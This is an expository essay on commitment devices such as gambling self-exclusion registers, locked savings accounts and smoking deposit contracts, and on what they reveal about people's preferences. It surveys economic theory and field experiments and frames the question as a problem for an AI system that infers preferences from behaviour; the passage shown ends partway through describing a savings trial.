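# Commitment devices and self-exclusion as evidence of what people want

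## What commitment devices are and what they might reveal

A commitment device is an arrangement people use to make one of their own later choices harder, less attractive or impossible. Some people take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink alcohol. Others lock away savings until a fixed date, install software that blocks certain websites, or stake money that they lose if they miss a goal. Gamblers can use self-exclusion, which means asking gambling operators, often by joining a register, to refuse them service for a set period.

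Suppose a woman who bets most Fridays joins an exclusion register one Sunday, barring herself from betting for a year. Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, a practice called revealed preference. That does not settle much here, because she chose both to bet and to bar herself from betting. A simple count favors betting, which she chose on dozens of Fridays, but she only had to register once to exclude herself for the whole year.

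This is a practical problem for a value learner, an AI system that infers what people want from their behavior and statements and acts on the result. If the system goes by her gambling on Fridays, it may help her find a betting site that the register does not cover. If it goes by her decision on Sunday to exclude herself, it will refuse when she asks for that help on Friday.

A first-order preference is a preference among actions or outcomes, such as betting tonight over not betting. A second-order preference, or meta-preference, is about which of one's own desires one has or acts on, and Harry Frankfurt built a well-known account of the will around desires of this sort. The Friday preference is first-order, but the Sunday preference may be either kind, since the register stops bets without changing her desires. She may have joined because she dislikes being moved by the wish to gamble, which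 would be a second-order preference. Or she may have joined because she wants the money to be in her account on Saturday and doubts that it will be. In that case she has an ordinary first-order preference about money and a low opinion of her own reliability.

### How the devices work

In their review *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) define a commitment device as an arrangement that makes some future choices harder, more expensive or impossible. It must mainly help a person carry out a plan that she might otherwise spoil, and it must have no strategic purpose toward anyone else. Someone who buys a concert ticket in advance narrows her later options but usually isn't guarding against herself, whereas someone who buys a single candy bar instead of a box may be. Because a purchase looks the same whatever the motive, Bryan and colleagues conclude that an observer has to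 examine motives and cannot rely on choice data alone.

The main kinds of commitment device differ in how they affect the later choice. Some, such as registers and website blockers, remove an option. *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice*, by the economist Schelling (1984), describes many everyday tricks that do the same, such as keeping no liquor in the house or ordering a hotel room without a television. The social theorist Jon Elster based his formal definition of commitment on removing options. As Verbeek (2007) restates it in *Rational Self-Commitment*, people commit themselves when they act now so that they will later have only some of the options they would otherwise have had, and when this act is easier and cheaper than the later action would be without it. Verbeek's example is a modern Ulysses who wants to get home for dinner and takes a street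 that does not pass his favorite bar.

Other devices leave the option open but attach a penalty to it. One way is to stake money, as in Schelling's suggestion that a smoker pay $100 to a political candidate she despises for any cigarette she smokes without twenty-four hours' notice. Disulfiram also works this way, since a person who takes it can still drink but will get sick.

Locked savings work by delay. Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, describes the Christmas savings account, in which customers make weekly deposits and get the money in November, sometimes at lower interest than an ordinary account pays. They accept the lower rate because the account keeps them from spending the money early. Delay should suit anger and craving especially well, since strong feelings fade quickly. Yet Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, observes that people rarely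 impose delays on themselves to counter passion, and he suspects that they may lack the means. Elster's earlier chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) adds another method, keeping oneself from knowing that an option exists.

Commitment devices of every kind also vary in strength. Hard devices impose a material penalty or remove an option, while soft ones work through effort, delay or embarrassment. Bryan and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum. A savings account that forfeits interest after a missed deposit is toward the hard end, and a separate account labeled "Hawaiian Vacation" is toward the soft end. A website blocker that its user can delete in ten seconds is barely a commitment. The same product can be hard or soft depending on its terms. An account that nobody can open for a year is hard because it removes the option of withdrawing during that year, whereas one that requires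 a day's notice is soft.

### Where the idea came from

The usual example of a commitment device is a scene in Book XII of the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release.

Those orders are the epigraph to the paper that brought the subject into economics, Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz imagined a consumer who draws up a spending plan and reconsiders it later, when everything she expected about her means and desires has come true. He showed that she will keep to the plan if she discounts all future dates at one constant rate, because the weight of 1957 relative to 1958 is then the same whether she looks from 1956 or from 1957. Under any other pattern of discounting by distance,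 the relative weights shift as the dates come closer, and in general she will abandon the plan. If she foresees this, she can restrict herself to plans that she will follow, or she can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for her future self. Strotz admitted to using such a device himself. He took his academic salary in twelve installments rather than nine, although he could have used the interest he lost by doing so.

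He thought the real puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often. His answer was that they are uncertain about what they will want and what chances will turn up, so they also give things up to keep their options open. The fact that a gambler never joins a register therefore does not show that she is content with her gambling.

Schelling, already known for his work on bargaining and military strategy, turned to the subject in the 1970s. *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978) describes smokers and dieters who behave like two people competing for control. His lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) describes the problem more exactly. A person wants one thing beforehand and another when the time comes to act, and her earlier self would, if she could, settle the matter in a way she knows her later self would reject. American law gave her little help,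 since nobody could make a legally binding promise to herself. One remedy Schelling imagined was to circulate a person's picture to put casinos off-limits to her. Self-exclusion closely resembles that proposal.

Elster gave the problem its classical name in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to a later book on the subject, he separates people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use. He also writes that he once treated constitutions as a case of self-binding but came to think that in politics people mostly bind others. He notes that Ulysses, who tied himself to the mast, also put wax in other men's ears.

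In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political economist Pelc (2026) says he often asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer seems easy in the poem because the goddess Circe warned Ulysses about the Sirens before he sailed. It seems harder for the woman on the register, who had no such warning.

### Four readings of the Sunday request

Her request may express a standing judgment against gambling. She has thought about it over some months and concluded that her life goes better without it, and she regards the Friday bets as lapses. On this reading, she suspects that her judgment will be worse on Friday, not just that she will want something different. Verbeek gives the contrasting case of Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls revolting and can see from older boys that he will soon feel otherwise. Mark has no reason to take precautions, because what is good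 for him will change along with his taste. Ulysses, on his way past the bar, does have reason to take them, because he suspects that his judgment will be worse at the door than it is now.

Or she may have acted in one passing mood against another. On Sunday her balance is low and she feels sick about it, but by Wednesday the feeling will have gone. Schelling describes a similar conflict from his boyhood. He admired a polar explorer who had toughened himself against the cold, so he resolved to sleep with one blanket too few. Every night he woke up cold, regretted the decision and swore to put the blanket back, but by the next bedtime he was warm and left it off again. He kept repeating the decision because he always made it while he was warm and couldn't feel the cold. Her Sunday mood may have the same advantage over her Friday mood, because Sunday is when she fills in the form.

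Ordinary changes of mood are different. Schelling points out that a person who wants music at one hour and conversation at another is not in conflict with herself, and will happily plan for a mood she is not in. If she expects to want the late movie, she checks that her hotel room has a television. She would ask for a room without one only if she wanted to stop herself from watching. So the register entry, if she made it freely and understood it, shows that on Sunday she wanted to overrule what she expected to want on Friday. It does not show whether her view on Sunday was steadier or wiser than her view on Friday.

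She may also have made a mistake. Bryan and colleagues describe a case they call the Runner's Dilemma. Rachel, about to start a ten-mile training run, signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. She believes that the benefits of running outweigh the drawbacks, but expects to believe the reverse once she is on the road. The contract does her good only if the $1,000 is enough to keep her running and the benefits really do outweigh the drawbacks. If the penalty is too small, she walks anyway and loses the money. If she has underestimated the drawbacks, she runs ten miles that were not worth running. That second error is easy to make, because pain fades in memory and she knows more about how running feels while she is doing it. The woman on the register can go wrong in the same two ways. She may think the register covers sites that it doesn't, or she may have signed up when she felt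 low on a Sunday and had forgotten how much she enjoys her Fridays.

Finally, she may be responding to pressure from others. Her husband may have threatened to leave, or an employer may have asked for proof that she has her gambling under control. Schelling found this the strongest objection to making self-binding legally enforceable. Once people can give binding assurances of good behavior, judges, parole boards, employers and spouses can demand them. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a woman convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilized. If the gambler signed only to keep the peace at home, her act is not a commitment device as Bryan and colleagues define it, although she is on the register on the same terms as everyone else. The readings can also overlap, since a husband's ultimatum may have finally made her think the matter through.

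### Observations that would separate them

What she does the next Friday is a poor guide to which of the four readings is right, though it is the most obvious thing to watch. All four are consistent with her trying to log in or committing a breach, which means gambling during her own exclusion period at a covered or an uncovered operator. Strotz remarked that we should expect people who precommit to regret it, at least for the moment, since otherwise they would have had no reason to do it.

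The timing of her request is more informative. If it came from a mood, it should follow heavy losses and fade within days, and she would probably withdraw it if she had to confirm it the following week. If it came from a standing judgment, she should still confirm it on an ordinary day. Schelling considered a rule like this for hasty contracts, requiring three ratifications at set intervals. Strotz trusted people to weigh one distant date against another, because no immediate pleasure distorts the comparison, and he was willing to let them bind themselves if the binding started a couple of years later. One could therefore ask her in March whether she wants to be able to bet in October. Her answer could still be wrong, but the temptation to bet tonight and the distress of last night's loss would affect it less directly.

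If a choice is a mistake, it should change as the person gains information and experience. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists conditions under which choices are likely to differ from normative preferences, roughly the ones that reflect a person's real interests. The conditions include limited personal experience, complexity, marketing by third parties, passive choice and choices whose consequences are spread over time. Several of these could apply to the Friday bets as easily as to the Sunday form. To correct for inexperience in settings that stay much the same over time, Beshears and colleagues recommend giving more weight to choices people make after many rounds. A woman who has been through one year of exclusion knows what it is like and which sites it covers, so if she signs up for another, her second request is better evidence of what she wants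 than her first.

Beshears and colleagues would also treat what people report about their own goals as some evidence. These reports help with the first three readings but less with pressure, because a husband who can make his wife sign can also make her say that she wanted to. What she says in private is better evidence than what she says in front of him. If she renews the exclusion two years after a divorce, his threats no longer explain her choice.

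## What choice theory lets an observer infer from self-restriction

The woman on the register bets on Fridays, but on a Sunday she barred herself from betting. Economists have worked out how much an observer can learn from choices like these without knowing about her marriage or her mood. They mostly use models of present bias, in which her preferences shift as the bet comes closer, and models of temptation, in which her preferences stay the same but having the bet within reach makes her worse off whether or not she places it.

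### Present bias

Strotz traced abandoned plans to discounting at a rate that isn't constant. The simplest pattern of this kind is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, describe as the most common model of choice over time in behavioral economics. A person who discounts this way values a stream of pleasures and costs at

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

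Here u₀ is what she experiences now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are what she will experience in later periods. The ordinary discount factor, δ, reduces the weight she gives each period by the same proportion relative to the one before. The present-bias factor, β, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies every term except u₀. If β is 1, she discounts at a constant rate and keeps to her plans.

Suppose δ is 1, so only β matters, and β is 0.6. A bet gives her 10 units of pleasure tonight and 15 units of harm later, in lost money and worry. Tonight the later harm counts for only 0.6 × 15 = 9, so the bet is worth 10 − 9 = 1 and she places it. A week earlier, both the pleasure and the harm were in the future, so β shrank them equally and the bet was worth 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3. She would then have given up as much as 3 units of immediate pleasure to prevent the bet, yet she places it a week later without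 having learned anything new.

Present bias causes this conflict only over some bets. If a bet gives her 10 units of pleasure tonight and between 10 and 10/β units of displeasure later (10/β is about 16.7 here), she will place it against her earlier wishes. This range narrows as β approaches 1. If the later displeasure is below the range, she approves of the bet both a week before and on the night, and if it is above the range, she turns the bet down both times.

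Estimates of β depend on what people are choosing. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies. For money they estimated β at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting. For other rewards they estimated it at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). The gap makes sense because the model is about when people enjoy things, and someone who receives $100 today need not spend it today. The lower figure is probably the better guide to gambling, since much of what a bet gives the woman in the example tonight is excitement. She is still more biased than average, because with β at 0.75 the later cost would count for 11.25 tonight and she would stay home.

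If someone chooses less patiently for tonight than for next week, an observer still can't conclude that she would like to be stopped. Ericson and Laibson list several other explanations. For example, she may suspect that delayed rewards will never arrive, or she may foresee the distant future less clearly. Neither gives her a reason to restrict herself. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, a 2026 theory paper, adds another explanation. It describes people whose patience varies at random, and who plan for every level of patience they might have and then follow those plans. In a limiting case, they choose exactly as a present-biased person who is unaware of her bias would.

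Her decision to restrict herself therefore provides evidence that her Friday bets and her plans for next week do not. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) shows that a person who believes her later self will share her present priorities will never pay to make her own payoffs strictly worse. Someone who does pay for that must believe that she has a self-control problem, though she could be wrong about herself.

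### Knowing one's own bias

Whether she looks for a commitment device depends on the β she expects to have on Friday, which economists write as β̃. A sophisticated person knows her bias, so β̃ equals β. A naive person expects to have no bias, so β̃ is 1. A partially naive person expects less bias than she will have, so β̃ is between β and 1.

In the example, she expects to bet only if 10 − 15β̃ is above zero, that is, if β̃ is below 2/3. If she is sophisticated, β̃ is 0.6, so she foresees the bet and will pay up to 3 to prevent it. Now suppose that β̃ is 0.7. She knows that she overweights the present and misjudges her bias by only 0.1, but she predicts that the bet will be worth 10 − 10.5 = −0.5 to her on Friday, so she expects to stay home. She therefore sees no reason to pay for a register that would keep her there, and she ends up betting on Friday.

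A week before the bet, she was as opposed to it as the woman who signed up. But her record now looks like a contented gambler's, because she could have excluded herself, didn't, and then bet. So failing to bind oneself doesn't show that one endorses what one does next. The same problem comes up in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), an experiment that offered some borrowers a structured payment plan. If the plan helps with present bias, borrowers who turn it down could be either time-consistent or naive, and their refusal doesn't show which. A survey measure of present bias did not predict who accepted, but it relied on hypothetical questions and has known weaknesses.

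Partial naivety can also lead her to choose a device that is too weak. Suppose β̃ is 0.65 and she agrees to a penalty of 1 unit, imposed later, if she bets. She expects the bet to be worth 10 − 0.65 × 16 = −0.4, so she thinks the penalty will keep her home. On Friday the bet is worth 10 − 0.6 × 16 = 0.4, so she bets and incurs the penalty. She wanted the same thing throughout but chose too small a penalty, so a breach like this doesn't mean that she changed her mind about gambling after signing up.

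Living under restrictions also doesn't prove that a person understands her own bias. Laibson (2018) points out in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* that people may join a restrictive organization because its members have done well in the past. A gambler who thinks she has perfect self-control might join a register because she saw that friends who joined were happier.

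### Temptation without a change of preferences

In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) explain why people want to restrict their own options, without assuming that their preferences change. They study choices among menus, where a menu is the set of options a person will later choose from. Joining the self-exclusion register amounts to choosing a menu with only abstaining over one with both abstaining and betting.

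Each option has two values. Its commitment value, u, is how good it is for her when it is the only thing on the menu. Its temptation value, v, is how strongly it pulls at her when the time comes. The value of a menu A is

W(A) = max(u + v) − max v

where both maximums are taken over the options on the menu. The first term means that on Friday she picks the option with the highest sum of u and v, a compromise between what she thought best and what tempts her. The second term subtracts the pull of the most tempting option. If she picks the most tempting option, its v cancels out and she is left with its u. If she picks anything else, she loses the difference in v, which is the cost of self-control.

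Suppose that for two gamblers, abstaining has u = 5 and a temptation value of v = 0. Betting has u = 0 for both, but v = 3 for the first gambler and v = 7 for the second.

| What the menu allows | First gambler (betting has v = 3) | Second gambler (betting has v = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Only abstaining | 5 | 5 |
| Abstaining or betting | 5 − 3 = 2 | 7 − 7 = 0 |
| Only betting | 0 | 0 |

With both options open, the first gambler abstains, because 5 is more than 3, but resisting leaves her 3 worse off than if she couldn't bet. The second gambler bets, because 7 is more than 5, and ends up no better off than if betting had been her only option. Both prefer the menu without betting, and the first would pay up to 3 to have it, the second up to 5.

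The main assumption, set betweenness, is that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the two menus combined are no better than A and no worse than B. A person who is never tempted judges a menu by its best option, so for her the combined menu is as good as A. Set betweenness also allows the combined menu to be worse than A, as it may be if B contains a temptation. Set betweenness follows if an option a person doesn't choose can never make her better off and only the most tempting option on a menu affects her.

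Both conditions can fail. Gul and Pesendorfer mention that temptations might add up, so a gambler could cope with a betting app or a nearby casino but not with both. The combined menu would then be worse than either alone. Ericson and Laibson mention the opposite possibility, that people may take pride in resisting. Such a person could refuse to join a register precisely because she never intends to bet.

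If set betweenness holds, an observer could use her ranking of the three menus to infer, before Friday, whether betting tempts her and whether she expects to resist. If she prefers the menu with only abstaining to the menu with both options, betting tempts her. If she also prefers the menu with both options to the menu with only betting, she expects to resist.

Betting records can understate how much a register helps people, as the first gambler shows. She doesn't bet whether she has joined or not, so a study that counted bets would find no effect on her, but joining saves her 3 units of effort every week. A person with present bias, by contrast, will pay for a restriction only if she expects it to change what she does.

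Eagerness to sign up is also a poor measure of weak self-control. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a person gains more from commitment as u and v move further apart, but she resists temptation more often as u + v moves away from v. The two distances can vary independently, so someone who wants many restrictions may give in less often than someone who wants few.

The second gambler, who always gives in, behaves just as Strotz's consumer would, but the two theories differ on whether the register helps her. In Strotz's account, her earlier and later selves want different things, so removing the bet helps one at the expense of the other. In Gul and Pesendorfer's account, her preferences never change, and she is clearly better off without the bet. An observer can't tell which account is right by watching her make more choices, because both predict the same ones.

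Treating u as what she really wants is a further step. Gul and Pesendorfer define u by how she ranks single-option menus, whenever she ranks them. If she fills in the form after a bad loss, u will include her feelings about it. She may also want the smaller menu for a reason unrelated to temptation. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) notes that regret can make fewer options attractive too, and models people who restrict their options because of how they will scrutinize the choice in hindsight. For example, a woman who bitterly regrets every winner she failed to back might prefer to be unable to bet.

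### When the menu itself is tempting

Gul and Pesendorfer assume that a gambler chooses her menu of later options calmly and feels tempted only afterward. Noor (2010), in *Temptation and Revealed Preference*, objects that menus can be tempting too. A menu that includes betting may attract her because it includes betting, and then she needs self-control to sign the self-exclusion form. If the temptation is so strong that she gives in and doesn't sign, an observer who follows Gul and Pesendorfer will wrongly conclude that betting doesn't tempt her, and perhaps that she thinks it better than abstaining.

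A simplified version of Noor's formula shows how this can happen. A menu for next week is worth W plus a fraction of the strongest temptation it contains, and the temptation is multiplied by that fraction again for each further week of delay. Suppose the fraction is 0.8 for the second gambler in the table, and ignore ordinary discounting. For next week, exclusion is worth 5 and keeping her options open is worth 0 + 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so she doesn't join. For the week after next, exclusion is still worth 5 but keeping her options open is worth only 0.8 × 0.8 × 7 = 4.48, so she plans to join then. A week later she faces the first comparison again and puts it off, and she can keep planning and postponing like this indefinitely.

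Noor's remedy is to look at what a person chooses for the distant future. Temptation influences a choice less the further away its consequences are, so he defines her normative preference, her view of what she should choose, as the ranking her choices approach as the delay grows. He attributes any difference between that ranking and her choices for tonight to temptation. One could apply this to gamblers by offering an exclusion that begins in six months. If a gambler keeps refusing to start today but readily accepts the delayed exclusion, Noor would attribute her acceptance to her own judgment and her refusals to temptation.

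This resembles Strotz's proposal for delayed binding, and it has limits. Noor's method needs a stationary setting, where her situation and tastes will be much the same when the delayed choice takes effect. If she expects to have less money in six months, or to have lost interest in betting, her choice will reflect that as well. As with Schelling's blanket, a decision made months ahead might also leave out things she ought to consider, such as how much she enjoys a Friday with friends at the track.

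Noor and Igor Kopylov later studied people whose determination weakens between making a plan and carrying it out. Their example in *Commitments and Weak Resolve* (2016) is a compulsive gambler who would rather see a movie than gamble heavily. On her way out, she tells herself that a little recreational gambling might be fine, or that she can easily stop, so she chooses the casino over the theater. Once there, she gambles heavily as usual. She has chosen a menu for an option she never takes, which neither Strotz's model nor Gul and Pesendorfer's allows.

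In their model, a commitment can also help someone who breaks it. In one of their numerical examples, a woman can stay near the couch or go to the gym, and she sets herself a penalty of 15 for anything less than a full workout. The penalty gets her to the gym, but she exercises only a little and incurs it. Judged by her own view in advance, this is worth 5 to her, whereas without a penalty she would have stayed on the couch, for a value of 0. They also argue that a ban on every bet can appeal to someone who sees nothing wrong with small ones, because allowing small bets gives her an excuse to go to the casino. If they are right, joining a register that bars all gambling doesn't show that a person objects to all gambling.

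### The value of keeping options open

So far she has known exactly what she will gain and lose from each bet. In practice she doesn't, and Strotz thought this was why people so seldom bind themselves. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, quantified this idea. He considers a person who has to do an unpleasant task once and can choose the day. The task is more unpleasant on some days than on others, and each day of delay also leaves her worse off. She can keep her choice of day open or commit in advance to doing the task on the first day.

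In his main example, β is 0.7, she knows her own bias, the task is equally likely to cost any amount from $0 to $40, and each day of delay costs $5. If she commits, she pays $20 on average. If she doesn't, solving the model shows that she waits for a day when the task costs less than about $14.70 and pays about $16 on average, including the delays. Someone with no present bias would act on any day when the task cost less than $20, and would pay $15 on average. Her procrastination therefore costs her only about $1, and committing would cost her about $4 more than procrastinating, so she is right to turn the commitment down.

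Partial naivety makes commitment less attractive still, and so does even a small price. Laibson finds that a setup cost of $5, including the trouble of arranging the contract, eliminates most of the cases in which a fully sophisticated person would want one. He concludes that researchers should expect demand for commitment only in special cases. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, report an experiment by Marco Casari in which a small price also reduced demand. Casari offered people a choice between $100 and a later payment of $110, and 65% switched to the $110 when both payments were further away. Among those who switched, 61.5% committed to the larger payment when committing was free, but only 17.9% did so when it cost $2.

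*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) shows that a little uncertainty can eliminate demand for commitment. Its example is a single gym visit, with an effort cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and a health benefit that comes later. If the cost exceeds the benefit at least 20% of the time, nobody with a β̃ of 0.8 or more wants any commitment contract.

For example, if the benefit and β̃ are both 0.8, she expects to go whenever the cost is below 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A contract that forces her to go helps when the cost is between 0.64 and 0.8, since she would otherwise skip a worthwhile visit. This happens 16% of the time and gains her 0.08 on average, or 0.0128 overall. The contract hurts when the cost is above 0.8, because she would be right not to go. This happens 20% of the time and loses her 0.1 on average, or 0.02 overall. The loss is bigger than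 the gain, so she declines the contract. The two would be equal if β̃ were 0.75.

Skipping a bet, like going to the gym, means the gambler gives up some enjoyment now to be better off later. A year on the self-exclusion register blocks bets that aren't worth it, but it also blocks the few that are, such as those on an annual trip to the races with her sister. If she expects enough of those, she may not sign up even though she knows she has a problem.

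People with a more serious self-control problem aren't necessarily more willing to sign a penalty contract. Carrera and colleagues point out that someone who expects to have a very low β on the night will also expect to ignore the penalty and pay it. When uncertainty is low, these contracts therefore appeal most to people who think their problem is moderate. When uncertainty is higher, they appeal less to people the more biased those people believe they are. A gambler who turns down a contract that would cost her $50 per bet may be convinced that she would bet anyway.

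People sometimes choose strict commitments despite uncertainty about the future. In *Self Control and Commitment*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues let people divide money between an ordinary account and one with limits on withdrawals. When both accounts paid the same interest, people put the most money in the restricted account when its limits were strictest. The paper shows that people who know they have present bias can reasonably prefer the stricter account even if they might need the money unexpectedly. Still, people in experiments accept commitment contracts much more often than Laibson's calculations suggest, and Carrera and colleagues attribute some of this to people misjudging what the contracts are worth.

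If the gambler understands what she is signing, an observer using the present-bias model can infer from her request for a year's exclusion that she expects to bet if nothing stops her. The observer can also infer that she thinks there will be few nights in the coming year when she would be glad to be able to bet.

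## Field experiments with savings locks and money at stake

Laibson's calculations suggest that few people should want to bind themselves, and that even a small cost should put off most of those who do. Economists have tested this with experiments in which people were randomly chosen to get real offers from banks and employers. Researchers measure the effect of an offer by comparing everyone who got one, including those who declined, with those who didn't get one. The estimated effect on people who accepted is usually larger but less reliable, because researchers have to assume that the offer had no effect on those who declined. They can't simply compare people who accepted with people who declined, because those who accepted may already have been keener to save or quit smoking.

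### Locked savings accounts

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank offered some customers a new account, SEED, that locked their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. They couldn't change the goal afterward. The bank made exceptions for medical emergencies, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but nobody used them in the first six months. SEED paid 4% a year, the same as an ordinary account, so customers earned no extra interest for accepting the lock. It didn't require further deposits.

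Of the 710 customers who got the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account. Nearly half were saving for a celebration, such as Christmas or a local fiesta, and a fifth were saving for education. In an earlier survey, the researchers had asked customers to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, and then between similar sums six and seven months away. Women who were impatient in the first choice but patient in the second, as a present-biased person would be, were about 16 percentage points more likely to open an account. Among men the difference was about 5 points, which could easily be chance. The questions were hypothetical, and the result for women is only marginally significant.

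After a year, people assigned to get the offer had increased their savings at the bank by 411 pesos (about $8) more than the control group had, or about 81% of what they had held at the start. Ashraf and colleagues estimated the effect at 1,715 pesos for those who opened an account. The money doesn't seem to have come from customers' other accounts at the bank.

Some of this could have been due to the sales visit, in which a marketer talked about the importance of saving and helped the customer set a goal. A third group therefore got the same visit without the new account. The SEED group saved 288 pesos more than this group on average, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. A measure less sensitive to a few large balances gives a clearer result. People offered SEED were 6.4 percentage points more likely to increase their savings by more than 20% than people who got only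 the visit. The account probably added to the effect of the visit, though it's hard to say how much.

Half of the locked savings accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos, about $2. The lock kept customers from taking money out but did not help them put money in, and only two signed up for automatic transfers.

Customers could leave once they reached their goals. In the first year, 110 accounts with a date goal matured, and the owners of 109 chose to keep the money in. All six customers who reached a goal amount moved their savings into a new SEED account, although time deposits paid more interest. Half of all accounts held only the opening deposit, so many of the 109 may have had too little at stake to bother withdrawing it. The six customers who gave up interest on larger balances are better, though very limited, evidence that people who had lived with the lock approved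 of it.

A follow-up, *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006), found that after 32 months the SEED group's savings advantage had shrunk to 164 pesos, or 33%, and was no longer statistically significant. Only 26 of the 202 customers had used the money for the goal they first stated. Even those who had used the account heavily didn't go on using it for new goals.

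This could mean that people no longer wanted to be bound. But the bank had also stopped promoting the account, and customers may have drifted back into old habits without deciding anything, or given in to husbands who wanted the money within reach. Ashraf and colleagues think it unlikely that customers had found they were saving more than they wanted to, because people offered the account were more likely than others to say they regretted spending and wished they had saved. However, the researchers asked about this after one year, so the answers can't show how customers felt as they later stopped using the account.

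The same survey is a reason to be careful with self-reports. Among women who had shown present bias, those who had received the offer were more likely to call themselves disciplined savers. Yet the researchers had found no evidence that these women saved more than other women.

### Deposits that smokers could lose

A savings lock only delays spending. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a harsher device with the same bank. The bank's marketers recruited 2,000 people they found smoking in the street, and 781 of them were offered a contract called CARES. To sign, a smoker deposited at least 50 pesos ($1) in an account that paid no interest. He could then add money but not withdraw it. Six months later he took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned all his money if he passed and gave it all to charity if he failed or didn't show up.

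The most a signer could get back was his own money, without interest, so he would have had little reason to sign unless he expected the contract to change what he did. Most people also seem to have understood the terms. Field staff made spot checks on people who had heard the offer, and more than 90% of those checked could describe its main features accurately.

Only 83 people, or 11%, signed. Take-up was about 12% when a bank employee came by each week to collect deposits and about 4% when smokers had to go to a branch. About 29% of signers had said beforehand that they wanted to stop smoking now, compared with 16% of those who declined. Signers were also more likely to say they avoided places that made them want to smoke, which suggests they already knew they struggled with temptation. By the end of the six months, the average balance had reached about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's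 income and as much as a signer would have spent on cigarettes over that time.

At six months, people offered the contract were 3.3 to 5.8 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test. The range reflects different assumptions about people who weren't tested. This result is open to doubt because signers knew the test date and could have passed by giving up cigarettes for a few days. The researchers therefore put more weight on a surprise test at 12 months, when no deposits depended on the outcome. The difference was still 3.4 to 5.7 points, half a year after the contract ended. By the researchers' figures, 9% to 15% of the control group had stopped smoking by then.

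Of the 83 signers, 54 failed at six months and lost their deposits, which averaged about 277 pesos. At 12 months, 14 of the 29 who had passed did so again, and 7 of the 54 who had failed now passed.

Twenty-one signers passed at 12 months. Even the lowest estimate of the offer's effect, 3.4 percentage points, amounts to about 27 additional people passing out of the 781 who got the offer, so signing the contract can't have produced all of them. The offer itself may have led some people to quit without signing, a possibility that Giné and colleagues raise, or the estimate may be too high by chance, since its margin of error is wide. In either case, crediting the whole effect to the signers overstates what the contract did for them.

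Signers were also too optimistic. Before hearing about the contract, 74% of them said they would quit, but only 35% passed the first test. Those who failed may still have benefited. Several reported spending less on cigarettes, and studies of smokers have found that even a failed attempt makes quitting later more likely.

Three years after the offer, the researchers interviewed three signers who had passed the six-month test. Two still didn't smoke, and both thought they would have quit eventually without the contract. The third had started again soon after the one-year mark. She worked in a go-go bar, where customers and co-workers kept offering her cigarettes, and said that the fear of losing her savings had kept her from accepting them while the contract lasted. Her relapse is consistent with her having wanted to quit all along and needed the penalty to do it. She still tentatively planned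 to quit within a year, but she wasn't sure she would sign the same contract again. That hesitation is better evidence of doubts about being bound than her relapse is.

### Giving up pay to be bound

People may agree to a free commitment device out of curiosity or politeness, but their choice is harder to explain away if they give up money for it. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) collects results from earlier experiments, including two in which people accepted worse terms of pay.

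In a field experiment, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) let data-entry workers choose a contract that halved a day's earnings if they missed a target they had set themselves. The contract paid nothing extra for meeting the target. A worker who cared only about pay and effort, and trusted herself to work as planned, would have had no reason to choose it. Take-up was still 36%, and those who chose the contract met their targets 97.4% of the time.

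Such a high success rate could mean that the penalty made people work harder, or that they had picked targets they would have met anyway. John points out that the penalty was large and the targets were cautious. A worker who was nearly sure of reaching a cautious target risked little by accepting the penalty. The choice still shows that some workers saw a use for the penalty, but it is less clear how much they wanted it.

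The other experiment, by Schilbach (2019), took place in Chennai, India, and made people's pay depend on a test for alcohol. When this was free, 49% chose it over pay that didn't depend on the test. When it meant giving up money, 32% still did. In Casari's laboratory experiment, by contrast, a small price eliminated most of the demand for commitment. A man who expected to be sober anyway might have accepted the free arrangement because he had nothing to lose. He would have had no such reason to pay for it, so the 32% are stronger evidence that people wanted help staying sober. They passed the test 63% of the time, which means many of them still drank.

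### Savings contracts that most people broke

John also ran her own trial in 2012, with 913 people from low-income areas of Mindanao, 94% of them women. Everyone the bank's marketers reached could make a savings plan for a large expense, such as school fees or house repairs, and open an ordinary account with a free 100 pesos in it. The bank then offered half of the sample an installment account that made the plan binding. A saver who accepted agreed to deposit a fixed amount every week or two for three to six months, and chose a penalty of at least 150 pesos, or 250 if her goal was large. If she fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account, gave the penalty to charity and returned the rest. The bank offered another quarter of the sample a locked account on the same terms as SEED.

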